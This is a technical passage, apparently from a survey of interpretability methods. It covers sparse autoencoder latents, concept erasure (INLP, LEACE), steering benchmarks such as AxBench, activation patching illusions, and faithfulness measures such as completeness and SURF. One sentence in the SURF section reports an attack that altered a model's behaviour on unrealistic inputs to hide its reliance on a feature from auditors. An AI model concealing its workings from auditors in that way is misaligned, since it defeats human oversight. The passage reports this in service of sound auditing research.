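The 113-task study also reports two discoveries that make the case less clear. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent that responds to ungrammatical text to find mislabelled sentences in CoLA, a standard test of grammar. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of CoLA's labels. Another latent separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops. The dataset was flawed because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

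Logistic regression could also find both problems. It flagged many of the same sentences, and when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they tried this after using the latents to learn where to look. They also acknowledge that a logistic regression gives one direction per task, whereas an SAE can separate several independent features that predict the same label. These cases show that such problems can be found without an SAE, but they don't show which method would more often find an unsuspected problem.

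Most of the discoveries are about the data, so the result on random models largely doesn't affect them. If a latent picks out headlines about protests, and those headlines do get more clicks, the finding holds whether the model learned the concept or merely passed on the words. For the same reason, the finding is little evidence of how the model that supplied the activations reaches its own output, which someone auditing the model needs to know. Peng and colleagues cite an example that does investigate this. Lindsey and colleagues found that a latent for "rabbit" was active in a language model before it wrote the line of verse ending in that word, then ran experiments that changed the model's activations.

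An auditor who finds no SAE latent for a dangerous concept cannot conclude that the model doesn't represent it. SAEs can miss rare directions, as they did in the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, and two SAEs trained on the same activations can contain many different latents. These omissions matter less to a researcher looking for hypotheses, because one good hypothesis is useful even if the SAE missed ten others.

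## What happens when a direction is added or removed

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in an activation by changing the activation and running the remaining layers on the result. If removing the "striped" direction lowers the zebra logit, something along that direction was contributing to it. TCAV's sensitivity predicts the effect of a tiny step along a direction, whereas an intervention takes a step of any size and measures the effect. If the edit changes little besides the concept, it gives more direct evidence that the model uses the concept than decoding the concept from the activations does.

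### Removing one direction

For a vector v of length 1, the dot product a · v is the amount of v in the activation a. Subtracting that amount gives

a′ = a − (a · v)v

Removing a direction v from an activation a means subtracting the part of a that lies along v. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (2, 1), their dot product is 2, so the result is a′ = (2, 1) − 2(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). This is the part of a perpendicular to v, which the removal leaves unchanged.

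Setting a · v to 0 can produce an activation unlike those the network normally produces. For example, if a · v is usually about 5 for striped pictures and 4 for others, 0 is far from both. The analyst can instead set a · v to its average value by subtracting ((a − m) · v)v from a, where m is the average activation.

The choice of v matters more. In the earlier two-number example of stripes and contrast, stripes raise only a₁, but the best linear classifier has weights (1, −0.8). Removing that direction leaves some information about stripes in the activations. The average activations of striped and other pictures still differ by (0.39, 0.49), and a new classifier can sort 59% of pictures correctly, down from 80% before the removal.

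The edit also creates a dependence on stripes that did not exist before. The new second number is 0.49a₁ + 0.61a₂, so a logit that depends only on the second number now rises by 0.49 when a picture has stripes. An analyst who saw this change might wrongly conclude that the model had been using stripes before the edit.

### Removing directions until a probe fails

Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) repeated the procedure to remove what was left of the concept. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes its direction, trains a new classifier on the result, and continues until no linear classifier does better than guessing. A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors whose dot product with its weights is zero. In the two-number example, the second round removes the only direction left, which erases contrast as well as stripes.

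Elazar and colleagues (2021) used this method to test what BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, depends on. In what they called amnesic probing, they removed a property such as part of speech from the activations and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Removing part of speech did far more damage than the control, while removing phrase boundaries, which probes could also detect, did very little. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, cite the experiment as evidence that probing accuracy need not match how much a property matters to the model's behaviour.

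The random control shows that the removed directions mattered, but not that part of speech was the reason. Kumar and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain conditions, a probe will give weight to features that are only correlated with a concept, even if the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. If most striped photographs show outdoor scenes, the probe's direction for stripes will partly encode outdoor scenes, and removing it will remove some of that information too. A single round of removal can leave much of the concept in place, while repeated rounds can delete features that the model needs for its task.

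### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues (2023) replaced the repetition with a formula, called LEACE. It rests on a theorem: no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, the activations with and without the concept have the same average. For a concept that is either present or absent, the edit is

a′ = a − [w · (a − m) / (w · d)] d

where d is the mean difference, C is the covariance matrix of all the activations, and w = C⁻¹d is the best linear classifier's direction. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, LEACE measures the concept with the filter and subtracts the pattern.

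In the two-number example, LEACE leaves a₂ unchanged and replaces a₁ with its best linear prediction from a₂, which is m₁ + 0.8(a₂ − m₂). The logit that depends only on a₂ therefore doesn't change, as it should. Replacing a₁ with its average would also make the two groups' averages equal, but it would discard the contrast recorded in a₁. The mean squared change is 0.61 with LEACE and 1.25 when a₁ is replaced with its average. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other edit that multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant can make the groups' averages equal with a smaller mean squared change.

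Erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models made their predictions much worse, while erasing random directions had almost no effect in most of the models.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If the tigers and zebras are at opposite corners of a square, and the lions and cows are at the other two, the striped and plain animals have the same average. LEACE then changes nothing, although a small non-linear network could tell the two groups apart. LEACE also doesn't correct for badly chosen examples. If they make d partly represent "outdoors", the edit subtracts that too.

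A model may still use a concept even if removing its direction has no effect. Suppose two numbers both record stripes and later layers use the larger one. Deleting either number alone leaves the output unchanged, so the model's dependence on stripes shows only when both are deleted.

### Adding a direction or fixing a latent

Steering with a vector v changes an activation a to a + αv, usually with the same α at every token. With an SAE, an analyst can fix one latent at a chosen value instead. The procedure encodes the activation, sets zⱼ to α, decodes the result, and adds back the reconstruction error a − â. All the other terms cancel, which leaves

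a′ = a + (α − zⱼ)dⱼ

Fixing a latent therefore also moves the activation along the latent's decoder direction, by an amount that depends on the latent's current value. Fixing zⱼ at 10 adds 7dⱼ if zⱼ was 3, and 10dⱼ if the latent was inactive. Fixing it at 0 removes the latent's contribution. Without the error term, replacing the activation with an imperfect reconstruction would also change the output, and the analyst couldn't separate that change from the effect of fixing the latent.

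### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of these methods. It tested instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the website Neuronpedia, which publishes names that language models have given to SAE latents, so each concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it.

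For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that expressed the concept, and the model under study wrote 72 ordinary responses for contrast. The supervised methods were trained on these 144 examples. The detection test used new examples, including difficult ones that used a related word in a different sense.

In the steering test, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept while one of the methods pushed it towards the concept. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contained the concept, whether it related to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

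score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

which is 0 if any rating is 0. Two answers that Jørgensen and Hansen later collected on the same benchmark show the effect. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered towards alcohol replied "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking. It got 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score was 1.5. Asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered towards China described Beijing. It also got 2 for concept and 1 for fluency, but 0 for instruction, and so 0 overall.

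Wu and colleagues chose the strength separately for each concept, using five of the instructions to pick the best of 14 values and the other five to measure the score. The averages over both models and all layers were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which trains edits to activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
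| LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For prompting, GPT-4o mini wrote a prompt telling the model to include the concept. This scored about 1.07 on the 9B model, by far the best result. On the 2B model, LoReFT did about as well as prompting.

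Prompting is the obvious way to get an answer about China, but we learn little from it about what a direction represents. Comparing the detection and steering columns is more useful for that. Linear probes and mean differences detected concepts equally well, but mean differences steered more than twice as well. This is what we would expect from Haufe and colleagues' argument about filters and patterns. Using the training labels to choose latents raised the latents' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 and slightly lowered their steering score.

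The detection test was fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so a method could do well by recognising vocabulary. The weak result for latents chosen by name agrees with the 113-task comparison, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the names were probably wrong or too narrow.

A low steering score can mean that the direction had no effect, that it had an effect that didn't match its name, or that it introduced the concept but ruined the answer. Fixing latents at a set value instead of adding their directions roughly halved the average score, to 0.088, even though both edits use the same decoder directions.

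### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

The names on Neuronpedia mostly describe the text that activates a latent. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that this text is the wrong basis for choosing a latent to steer with. They first multiply a latent's decoder direction by the model's output weights, after the usual rescaling, to find the tokens the direction would promote if no further layers intervened. They use a list of the 20 most promoted tokens to calculate two scores.

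The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on the list. For the output score, Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and greatly increase the latent's value. They take the token from the list that the model now ranks highest, and calculate

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

minus the same quantity without the increase. The score is close to 1 if the latent makes one of its own tokens almost certain, and close to 0 if it promotes none of them.

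Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In Gemma 2, latents in early layers tended to have high input scores, while those in late layers tended to have high output scores. One latent that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another latent, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, turned "She saw a" into a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

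Arad and colleagues then repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues' rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, after filtering | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |

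Much of the reported two- to threefold improvement appears before any filtering. The rerun used different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Within the rerun, filtering multiplied the scores by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed, while LoRA and ReFT-r1 are scored on all the concepts. The higher average doesn't help someone who needs to steer towards an omitted concept. The experiment does show that a quick test of a latent's effect can predict whether it will steer well, which its name often cannot.

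Researchers often steer with the SAE latents whose activity correlates best with the behaviour they want. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, these were not the most effective latents. Latents whose directions resembled a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, even if they ranked lower. This could happen when an SAE splits a concept among several latents, so it may make sense to steer with the whole group.

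### Giving the latents better names

Jørgensen and Hansen kept the benchmark but replaced the latents' names with topic tags from Stack Exchange posts. They matched the tags to latents in Gemma 2 9B, discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. They then steered by fixing each latent at a value between 100 and 575. With tags from several of the forums, the overall score came close to the one Wu and colleagues had published for LoRA, but stayed below the score for prompting.

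Tuning the strength probably explains little of the gain. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a strength for each latent and state that the original benchmark used one value for all of them, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did tune more carefully, with 20 instructions per latent and repeated cross-validation. But when they tested 100 random latents under their Neuronpedia names, the latents scored about as badly as in the original benchmark.

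The difference in how the tests selected concepts matters more. The original test fixed the concepts first and evaluated every method on all of them, while the new one searched a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for the clearest matches to a set of tags. Even under their old names, the selected latents steered better than random ones, so the procedure had found latents that were easier to steer with as well as better names.

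The new concepts were also easier, since a tag such as "baseball" is simpler than many machine-written descriptions, and prompting improved on them too. LoRA might have improved as well, but Jørgensen and Hansen used its old scores instead of training it on the new concepts. The "close to LoRA" result therefore compares latents on selected, simple concepts with LoRA on the original list.

The comparison with prompting is fairer, because both methods used the same tags. Latents scored almost as high as prompting on the concept rating alone, so the tags were mostly good descriptions of what the latents did to the output. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. At least in this setting, a well-tested name for what activates a latent also predicted its effect.

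Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same method. They call steering a form of "controlled damage", more useful for checking whether a latent is named correctly than for running a product.

### Why a good detector may not control the output

Choosing a better direction, or a better name for it, closes some of the gap between detecting a concept and steering the model with it. Work from 2026 suggests that part of the gap would remain even with a perfect detector.

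Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B questions about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A linear probe separated invented from real entities perfectly from layer 5 onwards. So did the difference between the two groups' mean activations, but adding that difference made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. Increasing by up to 50 times an SAE latent that responded to unfamiliar names did not change how often the model refused.

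In a second task, the model tended to wrap data in formatting marks. Subtracting the output weights for those marks from the output weights for an opening brace gave a direction that could both distinguish wrapped from unwrapped data and, when added, remove the marks from every answer. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

Unlike the first direction, the second comes straight from the weights that produce the tokens in question, so it is not surprising that it controls them. A model can represent the concept "this place does not exist" without this leading it to refuse to answer. The failure therefore reflects how the model handles unfamiliar names and is not evidence that the probe found the wrong thing.

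Galeone and colleagues also measured a cosine similarity of 0.12 between a hand-made detection direction and a refusal direction, with values between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. They built both directions from the output weights of short, overlapping lists of words. "I" is on the positive side of both and "The" is on the negative side of both, while "It" is positive in one and negative in the other. This overlap alone would give a similarity of 0.11 if the words' weight vectors were perpendicular and equally long, so the measured value may be weak evidence about the model. They concluded from their own tests that such an angle does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

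*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a similar failure across several model types and sizes. Probe directions detected hallucinations, but adding the directions corrected none of them. The paper recommends that a system with such a detector decline to answer or look up the facts when it detects a hallucination.

#### Three factors behind the effect of a step

Shafran and Geva offer a general account. They measure a concept by the total probability P of the next tokens that express it. Let r be 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others, and let Δ be the list of changes that a small step along v makes to the logits. Then

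change in P ≈ Cov(r, Δ) = SD(Δ) × SD(r) × Corr(r, Δ)

where the covariance, standard deviations and correlation all weight each token by its current probability. They call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment.

Suppose the next token is "green", "blue" or "red", with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the concept is "green". A step that raises the logit of "green" by a small amount ε has a capacity of 0.4ε, a responsiveness of 0.4 and an alignment of 1, so P rises by 0.16ε. If "green" had a probability of 0.01, the same step would raise P by only 0.0099ε. With the original probabilities, raising the logit of "blue" by ε would have a negative alignment and lower P by 0.08ε. The same direction can have any of these effects, depending on the text so far.

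Shafran and Geva tested this on four language models with 50 concepts and 16,000 passages, steering with mean differences. For each factor, they compared cases in the top quarter with cases in the bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. The formula implies a pattern like this for tiny steps, and the test shows that it remains a useful guide for the larger steps used in steering.

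In a typical context, the output's sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, only about 1% of the layer's dimensions. Mean differences had 26% more capacity than probe directions. The best direction for a concept also varied between contexts. In most of the models, the best directions from two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, and a direction taken from another context kept at most 40% of the alignment of that context's own best direction.

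They used this to train a linear probe for each concept on only the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive on average. Steering improved by 17% (Llama) to 118% (Gemma), while detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. An ordinary probe therefore gets a little of its accuracy from directions that have little effect on the output.

#### One latent, many effects

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, asked whether removing the same latent has the same effect in different contexts. In their Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, they ran Gemma 2 2B twice from the SAE's reconstruction, once with the latent and once without it, and subtracted one list of logits from the other. They repeated this in many contexts and averaged the cosine similarity between every pair of differences. A value near 1 means that the latent pushes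 the output in nearly the same direction across contexts.

Of the 10,632 latents that helped to represent which country a city is in and had enough data, only 25 had effects in one consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of SAE, had effects that lay in a few directions or showed some other simple structure.

Latents involved in copying words or applying rules from the prompt had consistent effects even less often, in 3 of 239 cases. A latent that helps the model copy an earlier word has to promote "apple" in one text and "car" in the next, so no fixed list of tokens can describe its effect. Such latents can still be essential. Removing nine of them together reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, while removing other, similarly active latents left it at 94% on average.

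The test is strict, however. It compares changes across the whole vocabulary and ignores their size. Suppose removing a latent always lowers "France" by 1 but also shifts thousands of other tokens differently each time, and these other shifts form a vector of length 2. The average similarity would be about 0.2, even though the effect on "France" never varied. The low counts show that most latents lack a single, consistent effect on the whole output, but they may still have reliable effects on the few tokens an analyst cares about.

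### Edits that leave the usual range

A model's later layers learned to process the activations that ordinary inputs produce, and steering can push activations far outside that range. For latents in the AxBench test, Arad and colleagues tried strengths of up to 100 times the largest activation they had recorded. The later layers' response to steering this strong may be weak evidence of how they normally process the concept.

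Language models usually rescale activations before each layer processes them. If an activation has length 10 and the edit adds a perpendicular vector of length 90, rescaling the result to the original length shrinks everything the activation contained before to 11% of its size. The edit therefore weakens information about the instruction and the grammar as well as adding the concept. This would help explain why Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made answers less relevant to the instruction, and why strong steering ends in repeated words.

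Shafran and Geva found that while the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the increase in probability from steering went to tokens already among the top 2.5%. In Llama and Mistral, steering brought in many other tokens only at strengths where the text was no longer fluent. Random directions showed the same pattern, so the appearance of many unexpected words at high strength is poor evidence about a particular direction.

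An analyst can reduce the problem by keeping a′ · v within the range that real inputs produce, and by reporting the effect at several strengths along with the effect of a random direction of the same length. Another option, called activation patching, is to take the new value from a real input.

### Effects through a pathway the model doesn't use

Patching along one direction replaces the amount of v in an activation b with the amount in an activation a from another input:

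b′ = b + ((a − b) · v)v

For example, an analyst might run a model on "The Colosseum is in" but replace the activation's component along the direction v with the value from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. If the model then answers "Paris", v seems to encode the landmark's location.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, describes how replacing a value inside a network can mislead even when the new value comes from a real input. For example, a layer might hold two numbers. The first is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, though a positive value would make the model answer "Paris". The model computes the location in some other way.

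Now let v = (0.71, 0.71). The Paris activation is (1, 0) and the Rome activation is (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0), and its dot product with v is 1.41. Patching the Rome activation along v adds 1.41v, or (1, 1), which changes it from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the model answers "Paris". The direction v distinguishes the two locations, and patching along it changes the answer, but only because the patch uses a difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the answer, to change the second number, which does affect the answer but normally stays constant.

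Removing v is misleading in the same way. It turns (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5), which again makes the second number positive. Patching each number separately exposes the problem. Replacing the first number has no effect because later layers don't use it, and replacing the second has no effect because it is 0 for both inputs.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed how widely this applies. They argued that Makelov and colleagues' technical definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would find intuitive and correct, and that the examples in real models came from how the directions were trained and evaluated. Their objection makes sense for directions computed from data, since these often have some component that the next layer ignores, and that alone is no reason to reject them.

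The two-number example still shows that a model may not normally use a direction even if editing along it changes the output. This is most likely when an analyst searches for the direction that changes the output most, because the search selects for effect on the output, not for normal use. In the example, a mean difference would give (1, 0), and patching along it would correctly have no effect. For a direction v found by search, the analyst can split v into the part that affects the next layer and the part that does not, then check whether activations along the first part vary with the concept on ordinary inputs. If they hardly vary, the edit has probably activated a pathway that the model does not normally use.

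## Whether the concepts can reproduce the model's output

Steering and ablation usually test one direction at a time. An analyst who finds that stripes raise the zebra logit still doesn't know whether stripes account for most of that logit or a twentieth of it. A stricter test is to predict the model's output using only the whole explanation, meaning the amount of each concept in a picture and its importance to each class. The rule that turns the explanation into a predicted output is called a surrogate. If its output is far from the model's, either the explanation is missing something or the surrogate combines the parts badly.

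### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of a classifier's accuracy survives such a test. They take the dot product of the activation with each concept direction, set small values to zero, and train a small network to turn the resulting numbers back into an activation. The model's own later layers then predict the class from that activation. The score is

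completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

With ten equally common classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time and the surrogate 74% of the time, completeness is (0.74 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.8.

TCAV can miss concepts that matter only in combination, as a two-concept version of one of their examples shows. A model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent concepts is present. Neither concept alone helps predict the output, so each has a completeness of 0, but together they have a completeness of 1. Adding either concept raises the output when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present, so both would get a TCAV score of 0.5, as if neither mattered.

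Yeh and colleagues divide completeness among the concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Their version, ConceptSHAP, adds the concepts one at a time in every possible order and averages the gain in completeness from each. In the example, each concept gets 0.5. But two exact duplicates would also get 0.5 each, even though either would be enough alone, so the values don't show whether a model needs both concepts or only one.

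Yeh and colleagues also trained concept directions to make completeness high. For a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, four directions reached a completeness of 0.97. A single number for how positive a review is might do nearly as well, which makes this result less impressive. The four ConceptSHAP values add up to 0.90, although in theory they should add up to the completeness score.

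Yeh and colleagues then added five short fragments typical of one concept to the end of every test review. Fragments of blunt criticism lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103. Fragments of a milder negative concept lowered it only to 0.364, even though that concept had the higher ConceptSHAP value. They suggest that the milder concept helps with weakly negative reviews that the other one misses. A concept's ConceptSHAP value, which is its share of completeness, is therefore a poor guide to how much adding the concept would change the model's output.

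Completeness can also be high for a concept that the model does not use. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that, for one yes-or-no concept and a model with two answers, the main term of the score depends only on how often the model gives each answer with and without the concept. Suppose half of the pictures show savannah, and the model answers "zebra" for 90% of those and 20% of the rest. Guessing "zebra" for every savannah picture and "not zebra" for the rest matches the model's answer 85% of the time, even if the model uses only stripes.

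*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests computing a completeness score for hand-labelled CAVs and collecting more concepts if the score is too low.

### Removing concepts in order of importance

Another common test removes the concepts from most to least important and records how fast the output falls. Ghorbani and colleagues did this for ACE, which finds concepts by clustering pieces of pictures. They assigned each segment of 1,000 test pictures to its closest concept, then removed or restored all the segments of one concept at a time. Restoring the top five concepts brought accuracy to about 80% of its original level. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had got right.

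They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class. This is good evidence that the network can recognize those classes from the segments without the object's overall shape.

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT, which factorises activations, by deleting concepts from the activation instead of the picture. They set a concept's amount to zero, rebuilt the activation from the remaining concepts and ran the later layers on it. The logit fell faster when they ranked concepts by Sobol index (the share of the output's variance due to a concept) than by TCAV score.

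Deletion curves depend only on the order of the concepts, so they cannot show whether the importance scores are the right size. At the last hidden layer, they are a weak test even of the order. Each logit there is a weighted sum, and Fel and colleagues later proved that four attribution methods all produce the best possible deletion curve at that layer. The test also starts from an inaccurate reconstruction. For a ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues measured relative reconstruction errors of 0.54 to 0.66 with PCA, non-negative factorisation and K-means.

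### SURF and its linear surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that deletion tests are too unreliable to use. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, may disturb other concepts, and can push activations outside their normal range. They cite an attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on a feature from auditors.

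They also object to surrogates like the one in the completeness score. A reader cannot work through a trained network in their head, so a complex surrogate hides part of the explanation. The earlier surrogates also ignore the importance scores, and their metrics check only the predicted or correct class.

Kumar and Ahuja define the error of an explanation as the average distance between the model's output and the surrogate's output over all inputs. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses the simplest surrogate they could justify. The predicted logit of class i is

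ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁z₁ + αᵢ₂z₂ + …

where zₖ is the amount of concept k in the activation and αᵢₖ is its importance to class i. Many methods find different concepts for each class, in which case the amounts also depend on i. SURF has no weights to train. It reports the mean absolute error of the logits over all classes, and half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

Suppose a model has two classes, and its last layer computes

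zebra logit = 3 × stripes + 1 × grass

cow logit = 0 × stripes + 2 × grass

A picture contains one unit of each concept. The first explanation below gives stripes an importance of 2 for zebras instead of 3. The second uses Sobol indices, which are 0.9 and 0.1 for the zebra logit and 0 and 1 for the cow logit.

| | Zebra logit | Cow logit | Probability of zebra | Logit error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
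| Model | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Stripes understated | 3 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Sobol indices | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.38 |

A deletion test on the zebra logit could not distinguish the two explanations, because both rank stripes above grass. SURF detects the understated importance. It also gives the Sobol indices a bad score, although they are correct as shares of variance and were not designed to be weights in a sum.

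#### Randomised explanations

To compare SURF with earlier measures, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose relative quality they knew. The exact explanation gives each class one direction, the weight vector of that class in the model's last layer, with the vector's length as its importance. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally replaced the directions too. A sound measure should find no error in the exact explanation and more error at each step. For a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object, the probability errors were:

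| Measure | Exact | Random importances | Random directions and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's surrogate | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's surrogate, trained on probabilities | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ConceptSHAP's surrogate, trained on logits | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |

ICE's surrogate rebuilds the activation and passes it to the model's last layer without using the importances, so random importances do not change its output. ConceptSHAP's surrogate, trained on probabilities, agreed with the model's predicted class for 97.6% of pictures when it used random directions, compared with 9% when it used exact ones.

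The 9% reflects a failure of training more than a flaw in the definition of completeness, which uses the best possible map from concepts to activations. With the exact directions, a simple linear map would reproduce every logit, provided no class's weight vector is a combination of the others. The trained network did not find that map. The 97.6% is a more serious problem because it means a flexible surrogate can extract the answer from directions that nobody chose for their meaning.

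SURF passes this check partly by construction, since its surrogate has the same form as the layer that supplies the exact explanation. That explanation is useless to a person because it only attributes the high zebra logit to the activation containing a lot of the zebra direction. Kumar and Ahuja accept that researchers need to assess interpretability separately.

#### The ranking of concept methods

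They then tested seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. Agreement is the share of pictures for which the surrogate and the model had the same top class.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
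| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

MCD represents each concept by several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD applies the same idea to image segments. CDISCO finds directions with a matrix decomposition related to PCA and ranks them using gradients.

The SAE was not the best method in every test. For a network that predicts facial attributes, such as whether someone is wearing glasses, MCD's surrogate got 96.6% of the attributes right and the SAE's got 81.9%. For a network that estimates people's ages, the SAE's surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average, which is substantial given that the network's own average error is 5.14 years. On VGG11, another object classifier, the SAE had the lowest errors but matched the model's top class for only 62% of pictures, compared with 94% for ICE.

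Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. For some methods, the low scores may reflect how SURF uses their importance scores more than the concepts themselves. CRAFT usually identified the right class, yet its probability error was almost the same as that of a random explanation. This could happen if its Sobol indices, which are small positive numbers, made all the logits too similar. The supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* sets MCD's importances to the dot products of its directions with the class weights, which already have the right scale for a sum. Fitting one scale factor per class before measuring the error would help to show whether the error comes from the scale of the importance scores or from the concepts.

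The SAE also had more freedom because it could choose the best five directions for each activation from a dictionary of 505 shared by all classes, while most of the other methods had a fixed set of five for each class. SURF requires those methods to predict, for example, the accordion logit of a zebra picture using concepts found only in pictures of accordions. Kumar and Ahuja give this mismatch as one reason for the high errors. The mismatch matters less to someone who only wants to know why the network recognises zebras than to someone who wants to explain the whole output.

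SURF is limited to the last layer, where the model's actual calculation is a weighted sum. In earlier layers, a correct explanation could fail the test because later layers combine concepts non-linearly, for example when the output depends on exactly one of two concepts being present. Even at the last layer, a good score shows only that the surrogate's sum matches the model's output on the pictures tested. If grass and savannah always occur together, the surrogate can assign the weight to either one and produce the same output. The only way to tell such concepts apart is to change what the model receives, which deletion does despite its problems.

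### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

For language models, researchers usually score SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations, but a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the model's output will stay the same. If an activation is (10, 1) and the SAE returns (10, 0), it has captured 99% of the squared length. But if the later layers use only the second number, the SAE has lost all the information that affects the output. An error in a direction that the later layers ignore wouldn't change the output.

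A perfect reconstruction can also explain nothing. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that an infinitely wide sparse autoencoder could give every possible activation its own latent. Only one latent would then need to be active at a time, but the latents would reveal no structure.

The same work also measures downstream loss, which comes closer to testing the output. Researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model continue, and record how much worse it predicts the next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. To put the result on a scale from 0 to 1, researchers often calculate

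loss recovered = (loss with activation deleted − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with activation deleted − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the reconstruction raises it to 3.2, and setting the activation to zero raises it to 11. The loss recovered is 7.8 / 8, or 97.5%, even though a rise of 0.2 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability 18% lower than before. The percentage is high because setting the activation to zero raises the loss so much. If the baseline instead replaced the activation with its average, and this gave a loss of 5, the same SAE would recover only 90%.

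Average loss can also stay the same while individual predictions change, if the model improves on some tokens and gets worse on others. The Kullback–Leibler divergence avoids this by comparing the model's probabilities for all tokens before and after the replacement. Kumar and Ahuja consider both measures useful for comparing SAEs but hard to interpret when judging a single one.

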